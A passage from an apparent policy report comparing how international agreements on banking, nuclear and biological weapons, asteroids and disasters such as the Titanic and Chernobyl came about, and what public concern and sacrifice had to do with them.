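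The committee's best-known rules concern capital, the money that shareholders lose before depositors and other lenders lose anything. The 1988 accord set minimum capital at 8% of a bank's assets, weighted by risk. A $100 loan to a company counted in full, so it required $8 of capital. A $100 mortgage counted for half and required $4, and a loan to the government of a rich country required none.

No legislature had to ratify the 1988 Basel accord. *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance* notes that the committee's charter is not a treaty and that its decisions have no legal force. Regulators write those decisions into national rules, which bind banks, whereas AI companies' safety commitments are voluntary. Almost every country with large international banks adopted the accord, including many that had no seat on the committee. They had a practical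 reason to do so, because a bank from a poorly supervised country may have trouble opening branches or borrowing abroad.

The rules failed badly in 2008. A 2004 revision had let large banks use their own models to estimate some risks, and banks entered the crisis with too much debt and too little cash. The insurer AIG, one of the most dangerous companies, was outside the rules. It had sold banks protection against losses on their loans, which allowed some European banks to hold less capital. When the losses came, the American government had to rescue it.

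The committee responded in 2010 with Basel III, which required banks to hold more and better capital, and finished it in 2017. Members also began to review one another's national rules, and many countries corrected theirs while the reviews were under way.

The United States still hasn't put the final part of Basel III into effect. In 2023 its regulators proposed a version that would have raised capital standards significantly, but it failed after opposition from Congress, the banks and members of the Federal Reserve's board (Mayer Brown, *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements*, 2026). In March 2026 they proposed a package that would complete Basel III while lowering capital requirements for banks of all sizes (ABA Banking Journal, *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements*, 2026). The package set no deadline (Bautzer and Wilkes, *One thing missing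 from US Basel III proposal*, 2026), and on 1 December 2026 the Federal Reserve was still preparing the final rules (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*).

The Basel Committee's history shows that regulators can agree on demanding rules without a public campaign, but not that they will do so before anything goes wrong. The committee was formed after the failure of the bank Herstatt, and its toughest rules followed a crisis. Herstatt's failure alarmed central bankers much more than voters, though, so officials may act in response to an event that most people never hear about. Such committees also attract little public attention, which gives industry a strong influence over them, and one powerful member can cause years of delay.

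The Basel rules cover most of the banks that could start an international crisis. Rules from a similar group of laboratory regulators would cover licensed laboratories, where many accidents could happen, but not a secret weapons programme.

### Controls on suppliers

A government or group that wants a weapon often can't make everything it needs. If only a few countries make the missing parts, they can stop it by refusing to sell them.

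India tested a nuclear device in May 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven exporting countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London the next year and published common guidelines in 1978. The group could include France, an important exporter that had not yet joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. Members keep a list of sensitive goods and generally sell the most important ones only to countries that accept international inspections. When a member refuses a sale, it tells the others, so that the buyer can't simply place the same order elsewhere.

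The Australia Group does similar work for chemical and biological weapons. It began in 1985, after UN investigators found that Iraq was using chemical weapons against Iran. Iraq had bought many of the ingredients and much of the equipment from Western companies. Neither group is based on a treaty, and both began because a shock had embarrassed exporters, not because voters were demanding export licences.

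Both groups can fail when a capable supplier stays outside. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan ran a network that sold uranium enrichment equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Pakistan did not belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and neither did Malaysia, where a factory made parts for Libya. Members also make exceptions for friendly countries. In 2008, under heavy American pressure, they agreed to allow nuclear trade with India even though it had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

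Export controls also don't stop someone who can buy what they need at home. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made the nerve gas sarin for its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, which killed more than a dozen people. Japan belonged to the Australia Group, but the cult bought chemicals within the country through front companies.

These controls suit a hazard that depends on scarce goods from a few manufacturers, when the main risk comes from buyers. They are much weaker when it comes from a supplier, because a supplier group does not restrict its members' own programmes. The countries that can make the most advanced biological tools or computer chips could also misuse them or have an accident with them.

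### Rules of a large market

A government that regulates a big market can change what companies do elsewhere without any other government's agreement. For example, a company might sell 1,000 machines for making DNA each year, 400 of them in a market that requires a built-in device to block dangerous sequences. If the device costs $1,000 per machine, fitting it to the other 600 would cost $600,000 a year. Making a separate version without it would cost $2 million, so the company would fit it to every machine.

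The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012, because the European Union's rules often spread this way. When the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended the law's main privacy rights to customers worldwide, including many in countries whose legislatures had never discussed those rights.

The effect weakens when a company can easily treat customers differently from place to place. Shortly before the same law took effect, Facebook changed its terms to move the contracts of about 1.5 billion users outside Europe, the United States and Canada away from its Irish subsidiary, putting them beyond the law's reach. If the company in the DNA example could turn off its blocking device with a line of code, it might do so wherever the law allowed. Strict rules on research, as opposed to sales, may also drive the work abroad. One interviewee in Nathan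 and Hyams's study warned that businesses might move to places without such rules.

Market rules can influence a careless foreign company that wants European or American customers, but they have little effect on a military laboratory, a terrorist group or a company that keeps its most dangerous product for its own use.

### Liability and compulsory insurance

Courts can influence safety without inspectors, because a company that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it. That reason is weak when a catastrophe would cost far more than the company owns. The economist Steven Shavell called this the "judgment-proof problem" in 1986.

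Compulsory insurance can help, since the insurer has more money than the company and will want to know how likely it is to pay. In the earlier example, a $2 billion company's laboratory has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. Without insurance, halving the risk saves the company's owners an expected $1 million a year. If the law requires $50 billion of insurance, a premium that matches the risk costs $50 million a year, and halving the risk saves $25 million. That is a much stronger incentive, but still far below the $5 billion a year that halving the risk is worth to the public. No private insurer could cover the whole loss, because the capital of all the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, was below $1 trillion in 2025.

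Nuclear power is an example of a government stepping in when insurers can't cover the worst case. In the 1950s, American companies would not build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them, and private insurers offered only $60 million of cover. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government money and capped total liability at $560 million. The industry pushed for the law, and there was little public demand for it. Under the current version, each site carries $500 million of insurance, and after a large accident the owners of every reactor must contribute, bringing the total to about $16 billion. This gives owners a reason to care about safety at other companies' plants, but victims bear any damage above the cap unless Congress decides to pay.

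Removing the cap doesn't solve the problem. Japan had no liability cap when three reactors melted down at Fukushima in 2011, and it required the owner, TEPCO, to carry ¥120 billion of cover for the site. In 2016 the government estimated the total cost at ¥21.5 trillion, about 180 times as much. TEPCO couldn't pay, so the government took control of it and provided money for compensation. Other companies may reasonably conclude that their governments would do the same.

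The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts impose extra damages on AI companies after smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophic. Companies would then pay for the risk before a catastrophe that could leave no one able to collect. The proposal works only if there are enough smaller accidents. If each award were limited to what a $2 billion company could pay, courts would need about 5,000 smaller accidents for every $10 trillion catastrophe to charge its full cost.

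Liability is most useful against a company that is careless, solvent and within a court's jurisdiction. States are harder to sue. The Soviet Union had joined neither of the main nuclear liability conventions before Chernobyl, and it paid nothing to foreign farmers who lost crops and livestock. The threat of a lawsuit also won't deter a person who plans to kill millions.

### When every capable state has to be inside

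Defenders of treaties answer that these instruments tend to leave out the actors that most need to be covered. Suppose the companies that handle 95% of the world's orders for synthetic DNA check those orders for dangerous sequences. The checks would catch about 95% of the dangerous orders from careless customers who choose a company at random, but someone planning an attack will look for a company that doesn't check.

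*Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues for binding rules on DNA screening, since an unregulated supplier in any country can become a safe haven. It also suggests that governments may not need a new treaty, because they could clarify that the Biological Weapons Convention and UN Security Council Resolution 1540 already require screening. The council adopted Resolution 1540 in 2004. It orders every state to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other private groups, and it became binding without ratification. Governments would still have to agree on a clarification, though, and the article says this is likely to be difficult at present.

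A Security Council resolution also can't do much about the states most capable of causing a catastrophe, because five of them can veto it. If the danger comes from governments competing with one another, each will hesitate to stop unless it can check that the others have stopped too. Export controls and insurance don't provide that assurance, but an agreement among the competitors might if it included inspections and some penalty for cheating.

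Such an agreement could begin with a few countries rather than nearly 200. If only five can build the dangerous technology, a treaty among them would cover the most likely sources, and the Hoffman study suggests that smaller negotiations do better. The five would still have to get the treaty through their own legislatures, and then decide what to do when a sixth country learned how to build the technology.

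## Agreements reached before any disaster and with little public concern

By the end of 1964, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had tested nuclear weapons. President Kennedy had warned in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. The two superpowers negotiated a treaty to stop any other country from building them, while most Americans were focused on other issues.

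### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1959, 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem. By 1965 only 16% did, and the subject soon disappeared from the list of urgent problems, according to Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* (1984). Magazines published far fewer articles about nuclear weapons after 1963. The Student Peace Union, whose conventions had attracted hundreds of delegates, disbanded in 1964 after only 25 turned up.

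Boyer gives several reasons why public concern about nuclear weapons fell. Relations with the Soviet Union had improved. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests above ground also reduced concern by making the danger look smaller. Testing continued underground, where it produced no mushroom clouds to film. The government promoted the benefits of nuclear power, and nuclear strategy became so technical that few outsiders could follow it.

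These polls measure salience, so they may understate how worried people were. Surveys that asked directly about nuclear war found that Americans' beliefs changed little between the 1940s and the 1980s. When a power cut hit the north-eastern United States in November 1965, many people assumed a nuclear war had started. Americans probably still feared the bomb but no longer ranked it above other problems.

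Officials were more concerned than the public about the spread of nuclear weapons. After China's first nuclear test in October 1964, President Johnson appointed a committee on the problem, which recommended making prevention a much higher priority. The main obstacle to a treaty was West Germany's possible access to nuclear weapons. The United States had been planning a fleet of nuclear-armed ships that its European allies would help to run, and the Soviet Union refused any treaty that gave West Germany a share in such weapons. After the United States dropped the plan, the two countries were able to agree, and they presented identical drafts in August 1967. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968. The US Senate approved it by 83 votes to 15 in March 1969, and it entered into force in 1970.

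The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets countries that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their weapons. These countries promise not to give them to anyone else and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. In return, they may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and members that have the technology promise to help them.

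The International Atomic Energy Agency carries out the inspections, which work much like an audit. Suppose a plant starts the year with 400 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg and ships out 1,050 kg. It should have 350 kg left. If inspectors measure only 341 kg, 9 kg is unaccounted for, and the agency treats 8 kg as roughly enough for a bomb. But if the measurements could be off by 1% of the plutonium received, or 10 kg, the inspectors can't tell a theft from a measurement error, so they also rely on cameras and seals.

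The audit originally covered only the material a country declared. Iraq belonged to the treaty but ran a secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the agency introduced an additional agreement that gives inspectors access to more places, but countries can decline to sign it.

Many specialists expected the treaty to fail. Boyer points out that the countries most likely to build nuclear weapons had not signed it, and quotes an analyst who wrote in 1972 that nobody expected it to survive for long without substantial disarmament by the superpowers. The superpowers kept building weapons for years, but the treaty survived, and nearly every country now belongs. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than Kennedy feared. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, while North Korea joined, cheated and announced its withdrawal in 2003.

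The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason more countries didn't build nuclear weapons. Many of its members never wanted them, and American pressure also stopped weapons work in Taiwan and South Korea in the 1970s. But the treaty gave that pressure a legal basis, and inspections made it harder to resume the work in secret. The treaty probably did constrain countries such as West Germany and Sweden, which had the skills to build a bomb and gave up the option.

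The superpowers gave up much less under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes how Boudreaux and colleagues compare the treaty with the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put all dangerous nuclear work under an international organisation. The Soviet Union rejected that plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both would gain from limiting the number of nuclear-armed states.

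Governments considered the Baruch Plan just after Hiroshima, when public attention was high, and it failed. The later treaty succeeded when few people were interested, but it asked far less of the countries that already had the bomb. Its negotiators also remembered Hiroshima and had lived through the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The treaty is therefore good evidence that governments can act after public attention has faded, but weaker evidence that they would have acted if the danger had never frightened anyone.

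### The Biological Weapons Convention

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. In February 1970 he extended the ban to toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. The country destroyed its stockpile over the next three years but continued research on defence against such weapons.

The American armed forces didn't depend on biological weapons, even though the programme had only just succeeded after 25 years of work, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*. Germs take days to make soldiers ill, and the wind can carry them in the wrong direction. The United States could also deter an attack with its nuclear weapons. According to *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy* (2012), published by the Nixon Foundation, which has an interest in flattering Nixon, the National Security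 Council overwhelmingly agreed that biological weapons were unnecessary.

Another motive, which *Biological warfare* considers more plausible than the official reasons, was fear that germ weapons would become a "poor man's atomic bomb". Each American success with these weapons showed poorer countries that there was a cheaper way to kill on a large scale. The United States had thousands of nuclear warheads, so it had little to gain and a lot to lose if other countries learned this. A ban would have suited it even if they had offered nothing in return.

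In March 1968 the US Army tested a nerve agent at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, and thousands of sheep died nearby. Some people credit the public outrage that followed for Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons. *Deception & Misdirection*, from the Capital Research Center, a conservative advocacy group, claims that the incident did more than any other event to bring the decision about. But nerve agents are chemical weapons, and Nixon kept the chemical arsenal, promising only not to use lethal or incapacitating chemicals first.

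The government was under some pressure, however. Critics in the United States and abroad objected to its use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. A chronology by CBW Events, which tracks chemical and biological weapons diplomacy, includes a 1969 editorial supporting Congressman Richard McCarthy, who had been asking about the sheep and about whether the country would respond to a biological attack with biological weapons. More than 5,000 scientists had signed a petition against biological warfare at the urging of Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist. Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger consulted Meselson after the two met by chance at an airport.

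This pressure came mostly from scientists, journalists and members of Congress, and mostly concerned chemical weapons. Nixon may have responded by giving up the weapons that the armed forces valued least. If so, the criticism helps explain why he made the decision in 1969, and the low military value of biological weapons explains why he gave them up but not nerve gas.

Britain had proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons, and the Soviet Union dropped its objections in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, to destroy any they have, and not to help anyone else get them, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). A member that suspects cheating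 can ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but the Soviet Union, as a permanent member, could veto any investigation of itself.

The convention has no inspections. The audits that work for plutonium would work badly for germs, because anyone with a small vial can grow more, and the same tank can produce a vaccine one month and a weapon the next. The Soviet Union also opposed foreign inspectors on its territory. The American government was willing to accept a treaty without inspections because it had already decided that it didn't need these weapons, even if someone else cheated.

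The Soviet Union cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention. Soon after signing, it expanded its weapons programme and hid much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that was supposed to make medicines. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Meselson, who had at first found that explanation plausible, later led a team that showed most of the victims had been downwind of the plant. President Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992.

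The convention therefore required the United States to do what it had already decided to do, and it failed to restrain the country with the largest programme. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) argues that biological weapons have spread less widely than many people feared and that the convention deserves much of the credit. This may be right, but the disadvantages that made the weapons easy for Nixon to give up would also have discouraged other governments.

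In the 1990s, governments tried to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention by negotiating a protocol that would have required countries to declare important laboratories and admit visitors. The United States rejected it in July 2001, arguing that the visits would fail to catch cheats and would expose the secrets of companies and defence laboratories. Within months, anthrax letters sent to journalists and senators killed five people. Although public alarm about germ weapons had never been higher, the United States still objected to inspections and refused the protocol.

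The convention still has no international organisation to run it. In 2022 its members agreed to increase its support unit from three people to four. The equivalent body for chemical weapons, the OPCW, drafted a budget of €87.6 million for 2025 (OPCW, 2024). The biological convention's members are also supposed to report each year on their laboratories, vaccine factories and unusual outbreaks, but nobody checks whether the reports are true. By December 2025, a record 117 of the 189 members had reported for that year (CBW Events, 2025).

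The same 2022 meeting set up a working group to strengthen the convention, including its verification. The group works by consensus, and it ended its December 2025 session without a final report. *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (CBW Events, 2025) describes how the members' annual meeting that month opened and closed on the same day because of procedural objections from Russia. Russia received no open support from the dozen or so delegations that spoke, but it could still block the meeting because decisions required consensus.

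By the end of August 2026, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the draft report, at least informally, but they don't have to stand by any of it unless they agree on the whole. Iran and Russia had raised most of the recent objections, while the United States questioned language about legally binding verification. Exporters and importers also disagreed about when a country may refuse to sell biological equipment, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Even full agreement would only create a new group to discuss verification, along with bodies to review science and help poorer members. The delegates had five working days left, from 7 to 11 December 2026, before the group's mandate ran out. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who had presided over the 2022 meeting, warned that failure could waste years of work.

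Low public interest may contribute to this slow progress, because a government that blocks the talks faces almost no political consequences at home. But voters in Russia and Iran have little influence over arms control, so a campaign would have to work through other governments.

### Planetary defence

Protection from asteroids also developed with little public pressure, and without a treaty. In July 1994 fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and left dark marks as large as Earth. That month a committee of the US House of Representatives asked NASA for a plan to find dangerous asteroids. In 1998 NASA set itself the goal of finding 90% of asteroids more than a kilometre wide within ten years, and it succeeded slightly late. In 2005 Congress asked for 90% of those at least 140 metres wide by 2020, but in 2025 NASA had still found fewer than half. NEO Surveyor, a space telescope to speed up the search,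 was due for launch in autumn 2027, according to the International Asteroid Warning Network.

The comet was an unusual focusing event because it was spectacular and hurt nobody. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 60% of Americans said that watching for dangerous asteroids should be a top priority for NASA, more than said the same about sending people to the Moon or Mars. But hardly anyone votes on the subject, so the issue is low salience more than low concern.

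International cooperation on asteroid impacts began in 2001, when a UN committee on outer space set up a team to plan for them. The committee's scientific experts were considering the team's proposals in February 2013 when a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured about 1,500 people, mostly with broken glass. The UN General Assembly welcomed the proposals that December. The explosion may have helped, but specialists had drafted the proposals before it happened.

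The proposals created two groups, IAWN and SMPAG. IAWN connects the astronomers who find and track asteroids. By early 2025 it had 61 members from 28 countries, and each member had signed a statement of intent (SMPAG, *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group*). In SMPAG, space agencies plan how a spacecraft might stop an asteroid. The group becomes active when an object more than 50 metres wide has more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth within 50 years (IAWN, 2025). Neither group can order a government to do anything.

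The asteroid 2024 YR4 was the first to cross the warning threshold, in January 2025. Astronomers estimated that it was between 40 and 90 metres wide. At the same speed, a 90-metre asteroid would carry about eleven times the energy of a 40-metre one. SMPAG met to consider the threat two days after the formal warning. At a later meeting, it concluded that it was too early to recommend a mission and planned to look again by about early May. The warning network had also decided in advance to write to governments again if the chance of impact rose above 10%, the agreed level for planning on the ground, or fell back below 1% (IAWN, 2025).

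The estimated chance of a hit rose to 3.1% before it collapsed, which is normal even for an asteroid that will miss. If astronomers know only that an asteroid will pass somewhere along a line a million kilometres long, and the Earth, about 13,000 kilometres across, is on that line, the chance of a hit is 1.3%. If better observations shorten the line to 420,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.1%. The chance falls to almost nothing once further observations shorten the line enough to exclude the Earth.

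People who have seen one asteroid alarm fade might ignore the next. Fixed thresholds help because officials then know when to act, regardless of the news coverage. But asteroid 2024 YR4 tested only the easy part of the system, since astronomers shared their data and sent a letter, and no government had to pay for a spacecraft.

Governments have managed without a treaty on asteroids mainly because their interests hardly conflict. Nobody profits from leaving asteroids undiscovered. The search also doesn't require every country to take part, since one country with a good telescope can warn all the others. If an asteroid threatened the United States with $12 billion of expected damage and a mission to stop it cost $10 billion, the United States would gain by paying for the mission alone, even if other countries contributed nothing. Laboratory safety can't be left to one country in this way, because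 a careful country can't make up for a careless one.

Rhodes and Kemp think the arrangement works well for searching and prevention, but they worry about what would happen if a major partner withdrew. They also find much less planning for the aftermath of an impact. A deflection might also cause a dispute, because a spacecraft that pushed an asteroid too weakly could move the point of impact from one country to another. Governments have not agreed who would decide on a deflection or who would compensate the second country. For a large asteroid found late, a nuclear explosion might be the only defence, but existing treaties restrict nuclear weapons in space. Governments would have to settle these questions quickly and under great public pressure.

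### Three treaties about unused places and weapons

Several other agreements from the Cold War covered places or methods that no military yet relied on.

| Treaty | Public concern, and how it is known | Earlier disaster or near miss | Cost to the main powers | Verification | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Probably low for Antarctica, judging by the lack of mass protest; polls show great fear of nuclear war in general | No disaster; Argentine forces fired over the heads of a British party in 1952 | Low; countries with territorial claims put them on hold without giving them up | Strong; leading members may inspect any station at any time | No nuclear explosions or weapons tests there |
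| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Low salience of nuclear war in polls | An American nuclear test in space in 1962 damaged satellites and put out street lights in Hawaii | Low; missiles on the ground were cheaper and more accurate | None for satellites; members may visit one another's bases on the Moon | No known nuclear weapons in orbit, but in 2024 American officials said Russia was developing one |
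| Environmental Modification Convention, 1976 | Probably low; the Senate held hearings, but there was no mass campaign | American attempts to cause rain during the Vietnam War | Very low; weather weapons had shown little military value | None; members can complain to the Security Council | American research fell sharply by 1979, and peaceful projects remain legal |

The evidence about public concern is poor for all three agreements, because pollsters rarely ask about subjects people aren't discussing. The Antarctic Treaty also dates from a year when 64% of Americans named war as the top problem, so fear of nuclear war may have helped it even if few people thought about Antarctica.

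Governments gave up little under all three treaties, and most of the treaties followed some incident that had worried officials. The Antarctic Treaty stands out because it also has strong inspections. Governments had no secrets to protect in Antarctica, so they had little to lose by admitting inspectors. The treaty has also become more valuable with time. Interest in Antarctic minerals grew in the 1970s and 1980s, and in 1991 the members, who were already meeting regularly, agreed to ban mining.

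Rhodes and Kemp think the Environmental Modification Convention discouraged research on weather weapons. But the research had produced little of military use, so it might have declined even without the treaty.

### Hazards without a treaty

Governments have done much less about several hazards that are at least as serious.

Rhodes and Kemp estimate that the largest volcanic eruptions occur about once every 17,000 years, compared with once every several hundred thousand years for globally catastrophic asteroid impacts. The chance of an eruption that could cool the climate and ruin harvests around the world is therefore about 0.6% per century. Eighty observatories in 33 countries cooperate, but no international organisation is responsible for volcanic risk, and countries use different alert levels. The exception is volcanic ash, which nine centres track for airlines because they can lose an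 aircraft that flies into an ash cloud. Airlines know what they need and can use a warning the same day. No industry has a similar interest in preparing the world for several years of poor harvests.

A severe solar storm could damage power grids across several continents. A storm in 1859 disrupted telegraph systems in Europe and North America, and a weaker one in 1989 left about six million people in Quebec without electricity for around nine hours. Large transformers can take more than a year to replace. Governments share forecasts, and American regulators have required grid operators to plan for such storms since the 2010s. No treaty requires countries to protect their grids, but one may be unnecessary. A country that protects its own grid gets most of the benefit, so national rules could provide most of the protection.

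Mirror-image bacteria don't exist yet. Many biological molecules can take left-handed or right-handed forms, and all known life uses the same set. A bacterium made from the opposite forms might escape immune systems, which recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, and might also have few natural predators. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards creating such organisms, warned in the journal *Science* that these bacteria could kill people, animals and plants on a vast scale. They recommended that nobody build them. The Biological Weapons Convention would forbid making mirror bacteria as a weapon, but not making them for medicine.

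Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight, for example with particles sprayed high in the atmosphere. According to Rhodes and Kemp, no binding international law deals directly with it. The Environmental Modification Convention covers only hostile uses and describes peaceful ones favourably. In 2010 members of the UN's biodiversity convention called for a pause on large projects, but their decision isn't binding and the United States doesn't belong to the convention. In 2019 Switzerland proposed a UN assessment of the technology and how to govern it. Several countries, including the United States and Saudi Arabia, objected, and Switzerland withdrew the proposal before countries had negotiated any rules.

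Geoengineering creates the opposite problem to free riding. Suppose that spraying particles costs a country $5 billion a year and saves it $50 billion in heat damage, but changes rainfall elsewhere, costing other countries $100 billion. The country gains $45 billion by going ahead, although the world loses $55 billion. An agreement would have to restrain the country that gains most.

### Why a list of successes would mislead

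The treaties above show that governments can reach agreements with little public concern, but we can't tell from them how often low concern prevents an agreement, because they are all cases where one was reached.

Suppose governments have reached agreements on 8 of 40 hazards that few people worry about, and on 6 of 10 hazards that many people worry about. The success rate is 20% for the first group and 60% for the second. Someone who studied only the 8 agreements in the first group might miss this difference and conclude that low concern is no obstacle.

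These numbers are invented. The real ones would be hard to find because negotiations that never began leave no minutes, whereas treaties that fail in the Senate leave records. Even if the rates were accurate, they would not prove that public concern caused the difference between them. People may worry more about hazards that governments can do something about, or governments may talk more about hazards they already intend to address.

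Low public concern might partly explain why some hazards have no treaties, but other obstacles would remain even if the public were frightened. Nobody can stop a volcano from erupting, scientists warned about mirror bacteria only recently, and countries disagree about geoengineering for reasons that have little to do with voters.

Successes are few, but the asteroid survey alone shows that governments sometimes act without a disaster or an alarmed public. It led to real work on a hazard that had never killed large numbers of people, and it began without any mass campaign. But the survey isn't a treaty, and it didn't require any government to give up something it wanted. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did require that of some countries, but it followed Hiroshima and years of public fear.

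### Cheap, shallow or both

Agreements that place little burden on governments often change little of what they would have done anyway, but there are exceptions. Searching for asteroids costs very little compared with a country's defence budget, yet astronomers would have found fewer of them if Congress had never asked for the search. The Non-Proliferation Treaty placed little burden on the superpowers, but it required some of the countries that promised not to build nuclear weapons to act differently than they otherwise would have.

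The Biological Weapons Convention required little sacrifice or change in behavior from the United States, which had already given up the weapons. The Soviet Union would have had to sacrifice much more to comply, and it didn't comply. The Outer Space Treaty and the Environmental Modification Convention seem to have required little sacrifice and mostly little change in behavior, at least in their early years.

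None of these agreements forced a great power to give up a weapon or industry it considered important. The Montreal Protocol came closer, but by then people had already heard about the ozone hole. This record supports the view that the outcome depends on how much governments must give up better than the view that experts can get them to agree on almost anything. Experts were important in the agreements on germs and asteroids, but their recommendations were also easy to accept.

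Agreements that require little sacrifice can still be worth making, because a ban usually becomes more disruptive once companies and armies depend on what it forbids. Nobody yet sells a product made with mirror bacteria, so governments could ban their creation now and lose only some promising research. If they wait twenty years, they might have to close laboratories and compensate investors.

Agreements to ban something nobody wants may lack inspections, because governments see little reason to pay for them. This was roughly the American position on the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. Biology has since become much more powerful, but more than fifty years later the convention's members are still discussing whether to negotiate verification measures.

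## Agreements reached after disasters

Governments have also negotiated right after disasters, when the danger was obvious. If serious protection depends on disasters, these agreements should come quickly, require more of governments than those reached when public concern was low, and still work years later.

### The Titanic

The British liner Titanic hit an iceberg and sank on 15 April 1912, and about 1,500 of the 2,200 people on board died. Its lifeboats had room for only 1,178. This was legal because British rules from 1894 set the number of lifeboats by a ship's size but treated all ships above 10,000 tons alike, and the Titanic was more than four times that size.

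In January 1914 thirteen countries signed a convention on safety at sea. It required lifeboat places for everyone on board, radios on ships carrying 50 or more people, and a jointly funded patrol to warn ships about ice in the North Atlantic. The convention was due to take effect in July 1915 but never did, because the First World War broke out.

The 1914 convention on safety at sea did not come into force as planned, but much of what it required happened anyway. Days after the Titanic sank in 1912, stokers on its sister ship refused to sail because they distrusted the lifeboats. Shipping lines added more lifeboats, which cost little compared with a liner, and several countries required them by law. Governments adopted a replacement convention in 1929. The current version, from 1974, covers nearly all the world's merchant shipping, and changes to its technical rules take effect on a set date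 unless enough members object.

### Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not announce the accident until two days later, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. That September, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted two conventions. One requires a country to tell others promptly about an accident that could send dangerous radiation across a border, and the other sets out how countries ask for and offer help. The notification convention needed only three states' consent to take effect, so it was in force by the end of October.

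Neither convention required countries to make their reactors safer. Countries can also ignore the duty to notify. In 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied responsibility, and no country notified the others of an accident.

The Convention on Nuclear Safety was adopted in 1994, eight years after the Chernobyl disaster. It commits members to review the safety of their nuclear power plants and to keep their regulators separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power. Every three years, each member submits a report and experts from the other members question it, but there is no penalty for a poor answer.

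Pressure from outside the Convention on Nuclear Safety did more to close the most dangerous reactors. Ukraine shut the last one at Chernobyl in 2000 after a deal with rich countries that included financial help, and Lithuania closed two of the same type as a condition of joining the European Union. Japan had taken part in the convention's peer reviews before the meltdowns at Fukushima in 2011. Switzerland then proposed amending the convention to require safety improvements at older plants. The United States and others objected, and in 2015 the members settled for a declaration that isn't legally binding.

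### Bhopal

In December 1984 toxic gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people within days. The plant belonged to the Indian subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company. India passed a broad environmental protection law in May 1986. That October the United States passed a law requiring companies to tell local people which dangerous chemicals they kept and released. American legislators were also responding to a leak from a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia that had sent more than 100 people to hospital in August 1985.

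No comparable global treaty followed. The closest is a 1993 International Labour Organization convention on preventing major industrial accidents. Only about 20 countries have ratified it, and the United States has not.

Fallout from Chernobyl reached other countries, whose governments wanted to hear about the next accident, while the gas at Bhopal stayed in India. A treaty after Bhopal would have protected people mainly in countries with weak regulators, and much of the cost would have fallen on companies based elsewhere. Public attention probably has little to do with the difference between the two cases, since Bhopal was news around the world.

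### The Indian Ocean tsunami

The tsunami of 26 December 2004 killed about 230,000 people. It took around two hours to reach Sri Lanka, and many of the roughly 35,000 people who died there could have walked to safety if someone had warned them. The American warning centre in Hawaii detected the earthquake within minutes but had no system for alerting most countries around the Indian Ocean.

Within six months, governments had set up a body under UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, to coordinate a warning system. They didn't need a treaty. Members share readings from earthquake and sea-level instruments, and each decides when to warn its own people. Like the search for asteroids, the system creates few conflicts of interest, because a country loses nothing when its neighbour also receives a warning.

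The system works best over long distances. When a very large earthquake struck off Sumatra in April 2012, regional centres sent bulletins within about ten minutes. But by then Indonesia had let its own network of warning buoys fail, because vandals had damaged the buoys and it lacked the money to repair them.

| Disaster and agreement | Months to an agreed text | Who joined | Ten years after the text |
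|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic: safety at sea, 1914 | 21 | 13 countries signed | Never in force, but the ice patrol was running and national laws required more lifeboats |
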